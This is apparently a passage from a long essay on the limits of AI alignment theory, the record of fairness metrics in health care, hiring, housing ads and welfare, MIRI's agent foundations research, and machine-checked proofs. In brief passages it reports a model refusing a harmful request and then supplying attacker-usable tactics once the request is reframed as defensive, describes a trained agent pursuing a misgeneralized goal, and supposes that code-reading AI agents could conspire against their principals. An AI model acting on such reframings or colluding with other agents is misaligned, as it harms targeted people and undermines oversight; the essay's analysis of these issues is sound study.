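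Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this either. "This person wants to do exactly what they do" is about as simple as any explanation, but it implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. The proof assumes that the machine has no information about how people fall short of their goals. Adding an assumption, such as that people generally dislike losing money, rules out many of the odd explanations. This makes learning from behaviour viable, but people have to supply the assumption, and deciding what counts as a mistake is partly a value judgment.

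Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as agreement. A person and a robot exchange messages until their estimates of some quantity, such as how well a task will go, differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had shown that if both start with the same beliefs, the number of messages needed doesn't depend on how many states the world might be in. Nayebi drops the shared beliefs, and the bound then grows in proportion to

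D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states. A task with 50 yes-or-no features has 2⁵⁰ states, more than a quadrillion. At one message a second, that many messages would take about 36 million years.

This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that agreement must take so long. A separate lower bound does show that no procedure can quickly reach agreement on exponentially many tasks, or among exponentially many agents. But people rarely need to agree about everything. Two engineers can agree that a bridge must not collapse without discussing every arrangement of traffic and weather. The theorem is therefore a good reason to limit what a person and a machine have to agree on. Nayebi also looks for ways around the huge number of states.

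Results about checking AI systems need similar care. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites proofs that no general procedure can verify alignment for every sufficiently powerful program, but Großmann concedes that these worst-case results leave open whether alignment can be verified for restricted systems.

### Helping defenders without helping attackers

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI system can be both helpful and harmless. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they instead claimed that they expected a coworker to do this to them and asked what to watch for, it listed tactics that an attacker could also use.

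They model the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which each player's gain is the other's loss. The AI can work out strategies that the players may be unable to find alone. Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions can't all hold:

1. In every game, the advice lets the defender find her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, the attacker still can't find his.
3. Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

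The proof works because the attacker can derive his best strategy from the defender's. In a large game, the hard part is finding which of the many possible moves are worth using. The defender's best strategy reveals this for both sides, so the attacker then only has to solve a set of linear equations. The theorem assumes that he can solve these equations and any problem the defender can solve.

The third condition is the easiest to weaken. A developer could vet users, have the model ask questions that a real victim would find easier to answer than an attacker would, or encrypt the reply so only the defender can read it. If the advice reaches only the defender, the conflict disappears. In practice an attacker may imitate a victim, so how much of the conflict remains depends on how well the model can tell them apart.

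The first condition is also very demanding, since the advice must be good enough in every game. A second model, in which the players lack information instead of computing power, shows what more selective help can achieve. Four situations are equally likely. The defender wins in two of them if she knows which one she is in, and the attacker wins in the other two if he knows. Each wins half the time if the AI gives no advice or always announces the situation publicly. If the AI announces the situation only when it is one of the first two, the defender wins three quarters of the time, even though the attacker hears the announcements too.

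This doesn't always work. In another game, both players search for a treasure in one of two places and split it if they choose the same one. A private hint would raise the defender's average share from half to three quarters, but a public hint helps both players equally and leaves her with half. Helpfulness and harmlessness therefore conflict in some situations and not in others. A developer deciding whether a model should explain a software flaw would have to find out which game the case resembles.

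## Fairness metrics in use

Governments and companies have used formal definitions of fairness since well before the theorems about risk scores. Their experience shows that a metric can fail because it measures the wrong thing, because people apply a reasonable measure badly, or because the people it governs change their behavior. Abandoning formulas would prevent only some of these failures.

### Health cost as a proxy for health need

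American health systems use software to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used program of this kind. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's costs as a proxy for need, since sicker people generally cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients.

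The program passed one fairness test, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had considerably more chronic illness than white patients with the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. The researchers later developed a version of the algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

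The developers had picked the wrong metric, but only another metric could reveal the harm. A doctor could not have seen the pattern from one patient's low score. Both metrics had the same mathematical form, since each measured whether a score meant the same thing for both races, but they used different outcomes. Choosing the outcome required deciding what the program was for.

### The four-fifths rule in hiring software

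US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, an 80 percent guideline for hiring tests, as a rule of thumb in 1978. It is not the legal standard for *disparate impact*, the unjustified or avoidable harm that a seemingly neutral practice does to a protected group. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) makes this distinction in its title.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the websites of 18 companies that sold software for scoring job applicants through questionnaires, video interviews or games. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed legal compliance or unequal effects on different groups, and three named the four-fifths rule. Every company that made a concrete claim about its software promised similar outcomes across groups.

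Several vendors built a model, compared its selection rates for different groups, removed or down-weighted features that correlated with race or sex, and tested it again. Selecting the top 10 percent of each group would be simpler and would preserve the ranking within each group. The US Employment Service once reported scores by ethnic group in this way, but Congress banned the practice in 1991. Vendors therefore use race and sex when they build a model but not when they score an applicant.

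The rule covers who passes a test, but not whether they can do the job. Suppose a test selects 30 of 100 men, all of whom would do well, and 30 of 100 women roughly at random. The selection rates are equal, but the test is useless for judging women, and some of the best female candidates lose out to weaker ones. Psychologists say a test has *differential validity* when it ranks one group more accurately than another.

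The 1978 guidelines require an employer to validate a test only if it has a disparate impact. Clients of a vendor that meets the four-fifths rule therefore have no legal need to show that its software works. Most of the vendors' websites did not make clear whether the vendors had checked that it does. Raghavan and colleagues looked only at public claims, so the vendors may have done more in private.

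This is the critics' strongest example. Officials meant the rule to start an inquiry, but vendors used it to avoid one, which is very close to the "rhetorical closure" that Selbst and colleagues described. More measurement is part of the remedy, and Raghavan and colleagues recommend that vendors monitor differential validity too. But they also want someone to examine the inputs. An employer can't learn from a selection rate whether it is reasonable to judge applicants by the cadence of their voices.

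### Meta's housing advertisements

A landlord can aim an advertisement at everyone in a city, but Facebook's software selects who sees it. In *United States v. Meta Platforms*, filed in June 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that this software relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta settled, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads.

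The settlement defines variance as

½ Σ | eligible share − delivered share |, summing over groups.

A group's delivered share is its share of an ad's *impressions*, the times the ad appeared on someone's screen. Its eligible share is its share of all ad impressions in the previous 30 days among the people the advertiser targeted. If men's eligible share is 50 percent and their delivered share is 40 percent, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible shares.

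Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numerical targets in January 2023. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, variance by sex must be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of ads, and variance by race must be no more than 10 percent for 81 percent. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. To meet the targets, it raises or lowers the bids it places for advertisers in the automatic auctions that decide which ad a user sees.

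In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 comparisons by race, variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. But the researchers couldn't see the true eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads with the system on, and some of the measured improvement comes from this method.

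Their findings about cost don't have this problem. With the system on, ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02 percent. In four of six tests with a hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, where the groups become more equal because the better-off group loses and nobody gains.

Variance is calculated from impressions, not people, so if the eligible shares are equal, showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero. The settlement also doesn't require Meta to maintain the total number of people an ad reaches. And because the targets count every ad equally, Meta could meet them without adjusting its largest campaigns. In a sample of political ads that Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19 percent of ads received 78.9 percent of the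 impressions. Their analysis shows that the settlement permits these practices, but doesn't show that Meta uses them.

The parties chose a measure that left out much of what people wanted from the settlement. The researchers recommend a better one, which counts people instead of impressions. They also tried splitting each ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

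The agreed targets may still have reduced the skew. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which it has no binding targets. When the researchers ran the hair-product ad without the system, 60 to 65 percent of its audience was Black. Labelling it as a housing ad cut that figure to about 43 or 44 percent, near the estimated eligible share of 42 percent, while labelling it as a job or credit ad cut it only to between 55 and 60 percent. This was one ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests that a voluntary promise achieved less than an enforceable target.

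Enforcement was also limited. Guidehouse, the outside firm that checks Meta's compliance, is paid by Meta and works from figures Meta supplies. The court's oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026 under the agreement announced by the U.S. Department of Justice.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such mistakes. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can ask for bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag can do harm. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It gave journalists its code, documents and summary results, which they analyzed in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

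The first model looked different depending on the measure:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure. The city chose the second measure, the *false positive share*, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

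That is a reasonable aim, but the measure depends on how many people in each group needed no investigation:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that needed no investigation.

The table implies that about 53 percent of Dutch applicants and 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to 13.7 percent as well, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch applicant. Fully meeting the city's measure would therefore still have left a gap that such an applicant could fairly complain about.

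When the city tested the first model on recent applications, it wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Engineers tried to correct this by giving more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, because the engineers had corrected only for nationality.

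The city announced in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In a pilot on live applications from June to August 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance of one finding a problem barely changed. The city abandoned the project that November.

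The model may have flagged too many people because more than half of the past cases in its training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the actual welfare population. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of people flagged. Nobody has clearly explained why the bias reversed.

The theorems rule out closing all the gaps, but a more accurate model might have narrowed several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict between measures when it describes it as a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

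Amsterdam's experience is evidence against assuming that a model that passes a test will keep passing it, but not against testing itself. The city kept measuring after it got good results, found that the model was failing by the standard the city had chosen, and stopped using it.

### New York's hiring law

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The law took effect in July 2023. Under rules from the city's consumer and worker protection department, an auditor divides the selection rate of each sex and racial group by that of the most-selected group and reports the result as the group's *impact ratio*. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum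 ratio.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions, including a person's, so two employers can use identical software and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

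Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those audits were below 0.8, but the low count is not reassuring because employers did not publish every audit. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The clients' caution makes sense, since the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published disparity could help someone bring an expensive discrimination case.

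In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. Neither study can show what a typical tool does, because both had to rely on what employers chose to publish.

The published ratios are also uncertain, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30 percent, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. In a worst case like the 0.6 example, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption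 that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

Some audits gave little evidence about real hiring. An employer could rely on data pooled from other companies that included few or none of its own applicants, and some auditors tested tools on invented applicants with random scores. Even with real data, the median may be the wrong cutoff. If a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women's actual selection rate is a third of men's.

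In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about the law were misdirected. Langley (2026) reports in *NYC Local Law 144* that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

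Random test scores and the median cut-off are bad applications of a simple measure. The larger failure was that employers changed what they published, and perhaps how they described their hiring, once a number could be used against them, as Goodhart's law would predict. But most of the room for evasion came from the hiring law's ordinary-English description of which tools it covers. Without any ratio, employers could have claimed even more easily that they hired fairly.

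### The law in late 2026

In the United States, federal support for measuring disparate impact has fallen sharply. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact alone. Workers can still bring their own cases, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

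The policy change also weakens New York's law, which relies on other anti-discrimination laws to deal with bad results. The main federal agency that might have acted on a low ratio has mostly withdrawn from such cases.

States have continued to add their own rules. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit them from using it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

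The EU AI Act classes many systems for hiring and for deciding who gets public benefits as high-risk, and requires their developers to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a numerical threshold. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. The Act's bans on certain uses, including some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

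Leaving out a threshold avoids the trouble that vendors made for themselves with the four-fifths rule. But developers will still have to measure bias, and either they, technical standards bodies, or a court will have to choose the measure. Amsterdam's table shows how much can depend on that choice.

### Managing without a metric

Giving up formulas would usually mean going back to human judgment, which measurements have shown to be biased too. Raghavan and colleagues cite decades of experiments showing that employers discriminate against women and ethnic minorities, and a review that found little improvement over 25 years. Amsterdam's caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men.

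Institutions that don't measure bias in their models can remain unaware of it for a long time. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. In Sweden, journalists published an investigation of a benefit-fraud model in November 2024, and the data protection authority intervened in June 2025. The welfare agency then suspended the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Public pressure, supported by the journalists' statistical evidence, led to a suspension that the agency had not made on its own.

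Other informal remedies have hardly been tried. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) suggests that social media companies ask people which ads for economic opportunities they want to see, instead of predicting what is relevant to them. This would give users some say, but someone would still have to check whether different groups heard about the same jobs and homes. New York's notices were also supposed to give applicants a choice, but trained students often couldn't find them in half an hour.

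The best informal warning came in Amsterdam, where the city consulted a council of welfare recipients who, according to Lighthouse Reports, sharply criticized the project. The council could object to scoring applicants at all, while the false positive share could only be used to compare how the model treated different groups. The city went ahead anyway and changed its mind only after the pilot produced poor results.

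## The record of agent foundations

Institutions applied fairness metrics to real people, so outsiders can check what happened. Nobody has applied the theories of agent foundations in that way, so a fairer test is whether the research met MIRI's own goal. Nate Soares described that goal in 2018 as clearing up enough confusion for people to think clearly about the risks of AI before the technology could cause a catastrophe. The test is therefore whether the research improved anyone's concepts, and whether it did so in time.

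Soares listed the conceptual progress that MIRI had contributed to by then:

- the understanding that accidents with advanced AI are an important risk
- the understanding that an aligned AI is possible at least in theory, because an agent with good goals has reason to keep them, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill
- early statements of problems, such as corrigibility and the difficulty a reasoner has in trusting a more powerful one
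- theories of how to choose when other agents can predict the choice
- *logical induction*, a theory of reasonable belief about unproved mathematics
- *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that let agents reason about others as powerful as themselves
- smaller results, including one about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code

The items at the top may matter most, but many people outside MIRI also argued for them, so it is hard to say how much credit MIRI deserves. The technical work is easier to judge. The best answer it produced is logical induction, and the best set of questions is *embedded agency*, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on.

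### Logical induction

One in ten seems a sensible probability that a particular digit of π, too far out for anyone ever to calculate, is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because the digit follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and the theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1 and every disprovable one a probability of 0. It describes a reasoner who already knows all the consequences of its beliefs, which real reasoners don't have time to work out.

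In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI treat beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day, the reasoner sets the price of each share to the probability it assigns to the sentence. Traders buy and sell the shares while a slow theorem prover announces more results each day.

The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. A trader exploits the prices if it makes unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

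Suppose a reasoner must price a new digit of π each day, always one too far out for any efficient trader to calculate in time, and it always prices "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents. If one digit in ten turns out to be a 7, a trader who buys every share pays 5 cents and gets back 10 cents on average. By keeping its bets small until earlier ones pay out, the trader can limit its risk while its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore move its price towards 10 cents. If an efficient program could detect a pattern in the digits, a trader could run that program, and the inductor would have to learn the pattern too.

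Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists, whatever theorem prover it works with. They did this by finding prices at which traders, taken together, don't want to trade. Imagine one trader who wants to buy 0.6 − p shares at a price of p, where a negative number means selling, and a bolder trader who wants 3(0.8 − p). Together they want

(0.6 − p) + 3(0.8 − p) = 3 − 4p,

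which is zero when p is 0.75. At 75 cents the cautious trader sells 0.15 of a share to the bold one, and the reasoner loses nothing to either. The full construction combines efficient traders into one "supertrader", which takes in more of them each day and limits how much each can lose. The supertrader can never make more than a small fixed profit. No single trader can then profit without limit, because its gains would have to come from the limited losses of the others.

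Before this, researchers had lists of properties they wanted from such a reasoner and no example that had them all. *Logical Induction* proves that formal versions of ten such properties follow from the trading criterion. For instance, the prices converge, and the inductor learns to recognize patterns among theorems before the prover confirms each one. This is good evidence of reduced confusion because the criterion, like Turing's definition of computation, has an independent motivation, and the desired properties follow from it without being added by hand.

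The guarantees set no limit on how long any of this takes. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the result would still be a logical inductor. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, calls it a "partial solution". Soares called it an interesting hint about why people say "probably" in mathematics, and "not a full answer" to how such reasoning works. The theory also leaves open how an agent should use these probabilities to choose what to do.

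### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through a screen, affects it only through a controller, and can model the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than the environment and made of the same material, and her own decision is one of the facts about it.

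Most formal theories of rational agents describe Alexei. The best known is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it could never be part of any environment it considers. Every real agent is like Emmy, and Demski and Garrabrant divide her difficulties into four:

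- **Decision theory:** Emmy will take only one action, so what does it mean to say that another would have been worse?
- **Embedded world-models:** How can she learn about a world too large to fit in her head, when every hypothesis she can hold is false in some respect?
- **Robust delegation:** How can she build a more intelligent successor, or become one, and be sure it will still serve her goals?
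- **Subsystem alignment:** How can she keep her own parts from working against her? A part that she sets up to make money might propose plans that earn a fortune and ruin everything else she wants.

These problems overlap, but the clearest example comes from the question about decisions. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what it will receive in each case. The agent takes the $5 if it proves that doing so pays more, and otherwise it takes the $10.

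Let P be the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0." The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. Then I will find it and take the $5.
2. I will then get $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. I will not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

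*Löb's theorem*, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, implies that a system that can prove step 4 can also prove P. With enough time, the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Ordinary probability doesn't help, because if the agent is certain it won't take the $10, calculating the expected payoff from taking it requires dividing zero by zero.

People take the $10 without any theory, and it is hard to imagine a current AI system doing otherwise, so the example shows a gap in theories of choice more than a danger in present machines. The gap is surprising because "pick the action with the best consequences" sounds like a complete instruction. Someone who has read the example will know what that formula is missing for an agent that can predict itself. This is deconfusion in Soares's sense, although the example doesn't replace the false belief it removes with a true one.

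Demski and Garrabrant solved none of the four problems and presented their article as an informal survey of obstacles, but the names they gave the problems guided later work. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes two frameworks as the organisation's most interesting public research of that year. Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* treat the boundary between agent and environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation. Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism* deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true world.

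Experimenters have also found something close to one of the worries about subsystems, that a search for a good program will turn up one with a different aim. Levine describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still moved right. This case is much simpler than what Demski and Garrabrant had in mind, but it suggests that the problem they named is real.

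### MIRI after 2018

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research alongside agent foundations. Its researchers wanted a new basis for optimization that was transparent by design and could replace the way engineers train neural networks. They wrote software to test their intuitions and kept the technical details private. Soares reported in 2018 that none of them expected the work to fail soon.

By December 2020 Soares had concluded that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. According to MIRI, he didn't know whether to blame the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon general AI might arrive. Outsiders could hardly judge which explanation was right, because they had not seen the work.

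MIRI continued its agent foundations research on a smaller scale after this failure, which is sometimes mistaken for the failure of agent foundations itself. Still, the discouragement spread. A colleague later reported that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment efforts had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to spend their own time on. According to the colleague, some of MIRI's research had produced results, but too slowly to affect whether humanity survived.

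MIRI (2024) then announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and they had been encouraged by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger in 2023. Their main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

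The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored it, had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in the time available. Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) says more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month. An employee who commented on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, giving a personal opinion, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

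The people who had led the programme judged that it had failed to deliver in time. They based this partly on forecasts of when general AI would arrive. In an autumn 2023 poll, most MIRI researchers expected it in under ten years. A reader of MIRI's announcement replied that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence about the problem. The reader added that conceptual progress can look like nothing until it suddenly arrives. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but were too attached to older notions of space and time to take the last step. This is a fair reason not to call the problem hopeless, but it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough by a particular date.

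The work continues in smaller groups. Iliad, which organizes conferences on the mathematics of alignment, scheduled its third Agent Foundations meeting for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University, with about 35 places. Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood run a research fellowship called Dovetail. A much larger organization, Resolution, started in 2026 with researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. It hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Agent foundations is one of many areas it may draw on, and it expects to apply some of the ideas to existing language models.

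### Does a theory of agents need experiments?

In his 2025 essay *Agent foundations*, Altair argues that experiments are irrelevant to his research because the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. People sometimes ask what experiments he plans to run, which he compares to asking why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He also doesn't think he lacks data. In his view, researchers already know the rules by which computers and learning algorithms work, but don't understand what follows from them. He cites Turing, who seems not to have needed experiments for his 1936 paper, and cosmologists, who worked out the early history of the universe without being able to intervene in it.

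A self-described outsider replied to the essay that researchers already have agents to study, namely people and existing AI models, and that the models are easy to test. If a theory of agency doesn't cover either, the critic saw little reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems, which may not be very different. The critic also asked how far real systems behave like agents, since people do in some respects and not in others, and argued that only observation can show which.

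The critic also objected to the comparison with Turing because computation may be an unusually tidy concept, and people tend to forget the many formal theories that came to nothing. Researchers who rely on the comparison are assuming that "agent" will turn out like "computation", which they still have to show.

Another commenter defended thinking from first principles with examples including Turing machines, Einstein's thought experiments and Leo Szilard's answer to Maxwell's demon. The commenter accepted that most theories fail, but said that most experiments are forgotten too and that pure thought accounts for a large share of scientific progress.

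Maxwell's demon is an imaginary creature that sorts molecules so that heat flows from cold to hot for free, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Szilard simplified the puzzle in 1929 to a single molecule in a box. A demon that knows which half the molecule is in can insert a partition and let the molecule push it, gaining energy of

kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Szilard concluded that the demon must pay at least as much for its one bit of information. He did no experiment, yet he connected information to energy decades before anyone could measure the connection.

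The critic answered that such ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them, corrected them and threw out the bad ones. Szilard's case fits both descriptions. He reasoned from a law that rested on a century of measurements. Later theorists found that he had attributed the demon's entropy production to the wrong step. The demon must release heat when it erases its record, and physicists confirmed this in the laboratory in 2012.

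Turing's example also helps the critic more than Altair allows. Turing didn't need a laboratory, but he defined computation by making claims about people who already calculated for a living, and any reader could compare those claims with what such people did. By that standard, agent foundations doesn't need experiments at every stage, but its definitions should imply falsifiable claims about people, animals or current AI models. One researcher in the same discussion claimed to be seeking a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and a sceptic asked to see some of those predictions.

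### Open problems for mathematicians

Levine's *Math for AI Safety* contains one result that comes close to what the critic asked for. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent keeps performing well when someone changes how its surroundings work, it must effectively have a causal model. They also proved that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. A thermostat doesn't keep performing well under such changes, because it would cool a cold room further if someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater.

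To see how the recovery works, suppose an agent must choose between two treatments. Treatment A works only on patients with some hidden condition, and treatment B only on those without it. Researchers vary the share α of patients who have the condition, and tell the agent. It switches from B to A when α passes 0.4. At that point it must consider the treatments equally good, so

0.4 × (A's success rate) = 0.6 × (B's success rate).

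The agent therefore believes that B works on B's patients two thirds as often as A works on A's patients. Repeating this with other changes reveals the rest of the model. The theorem assumes that the observer knows what the agent wants and can watch it in unlimited trials. Levine asks mathematicians how many trials are enough when each one reveals a single choice.

Another of Levine's problems comes directly from MIRI's work on cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. They can prove that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate.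 Löb's theorem, which led to the mistake of the agent with the $5 bill, here implies that such a proof does exist.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch showed that two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough, and Levine asks how high it has to be. An answer would matter for AI agents that make deals with each other. These agents might also use the same openness about their source code to conspire against the people they work for.

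Levine poses eight problems. Most of the others concern trained neural networks. One is how a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, and another is whether the agent in the coin game will follow the coin if it sees a few levels with the coin elsewhere. Most of these problems already have the definitions they need. An exception is the problem about networks that learn in sudden steps, which requires a measure of a network's complexity at a point where the usual definition fails, so that, as Levine writes, "the definition itself is part of the problem".

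### When proofs become cheap

AI systems now prove difficult theorems, often in a form a computer can check. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

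A checked proof shows that the statement in the code is true, but someone still has to make sure it is the intended statement. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, quotes Xena's finding that in about 38 of 290 cases, OpenAI's code didn't state the main theorem of the paper it accompanied. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

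Agent foundations has already benefited from AI help with proofs. In July 2026, while checking one of Levine's problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof about FairBots with limited proof length and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's conditions, and others have since proved a version of it in Lean. As with the new proof for natural latents, people had already chosen the theorem's concepts before the model worked on it.

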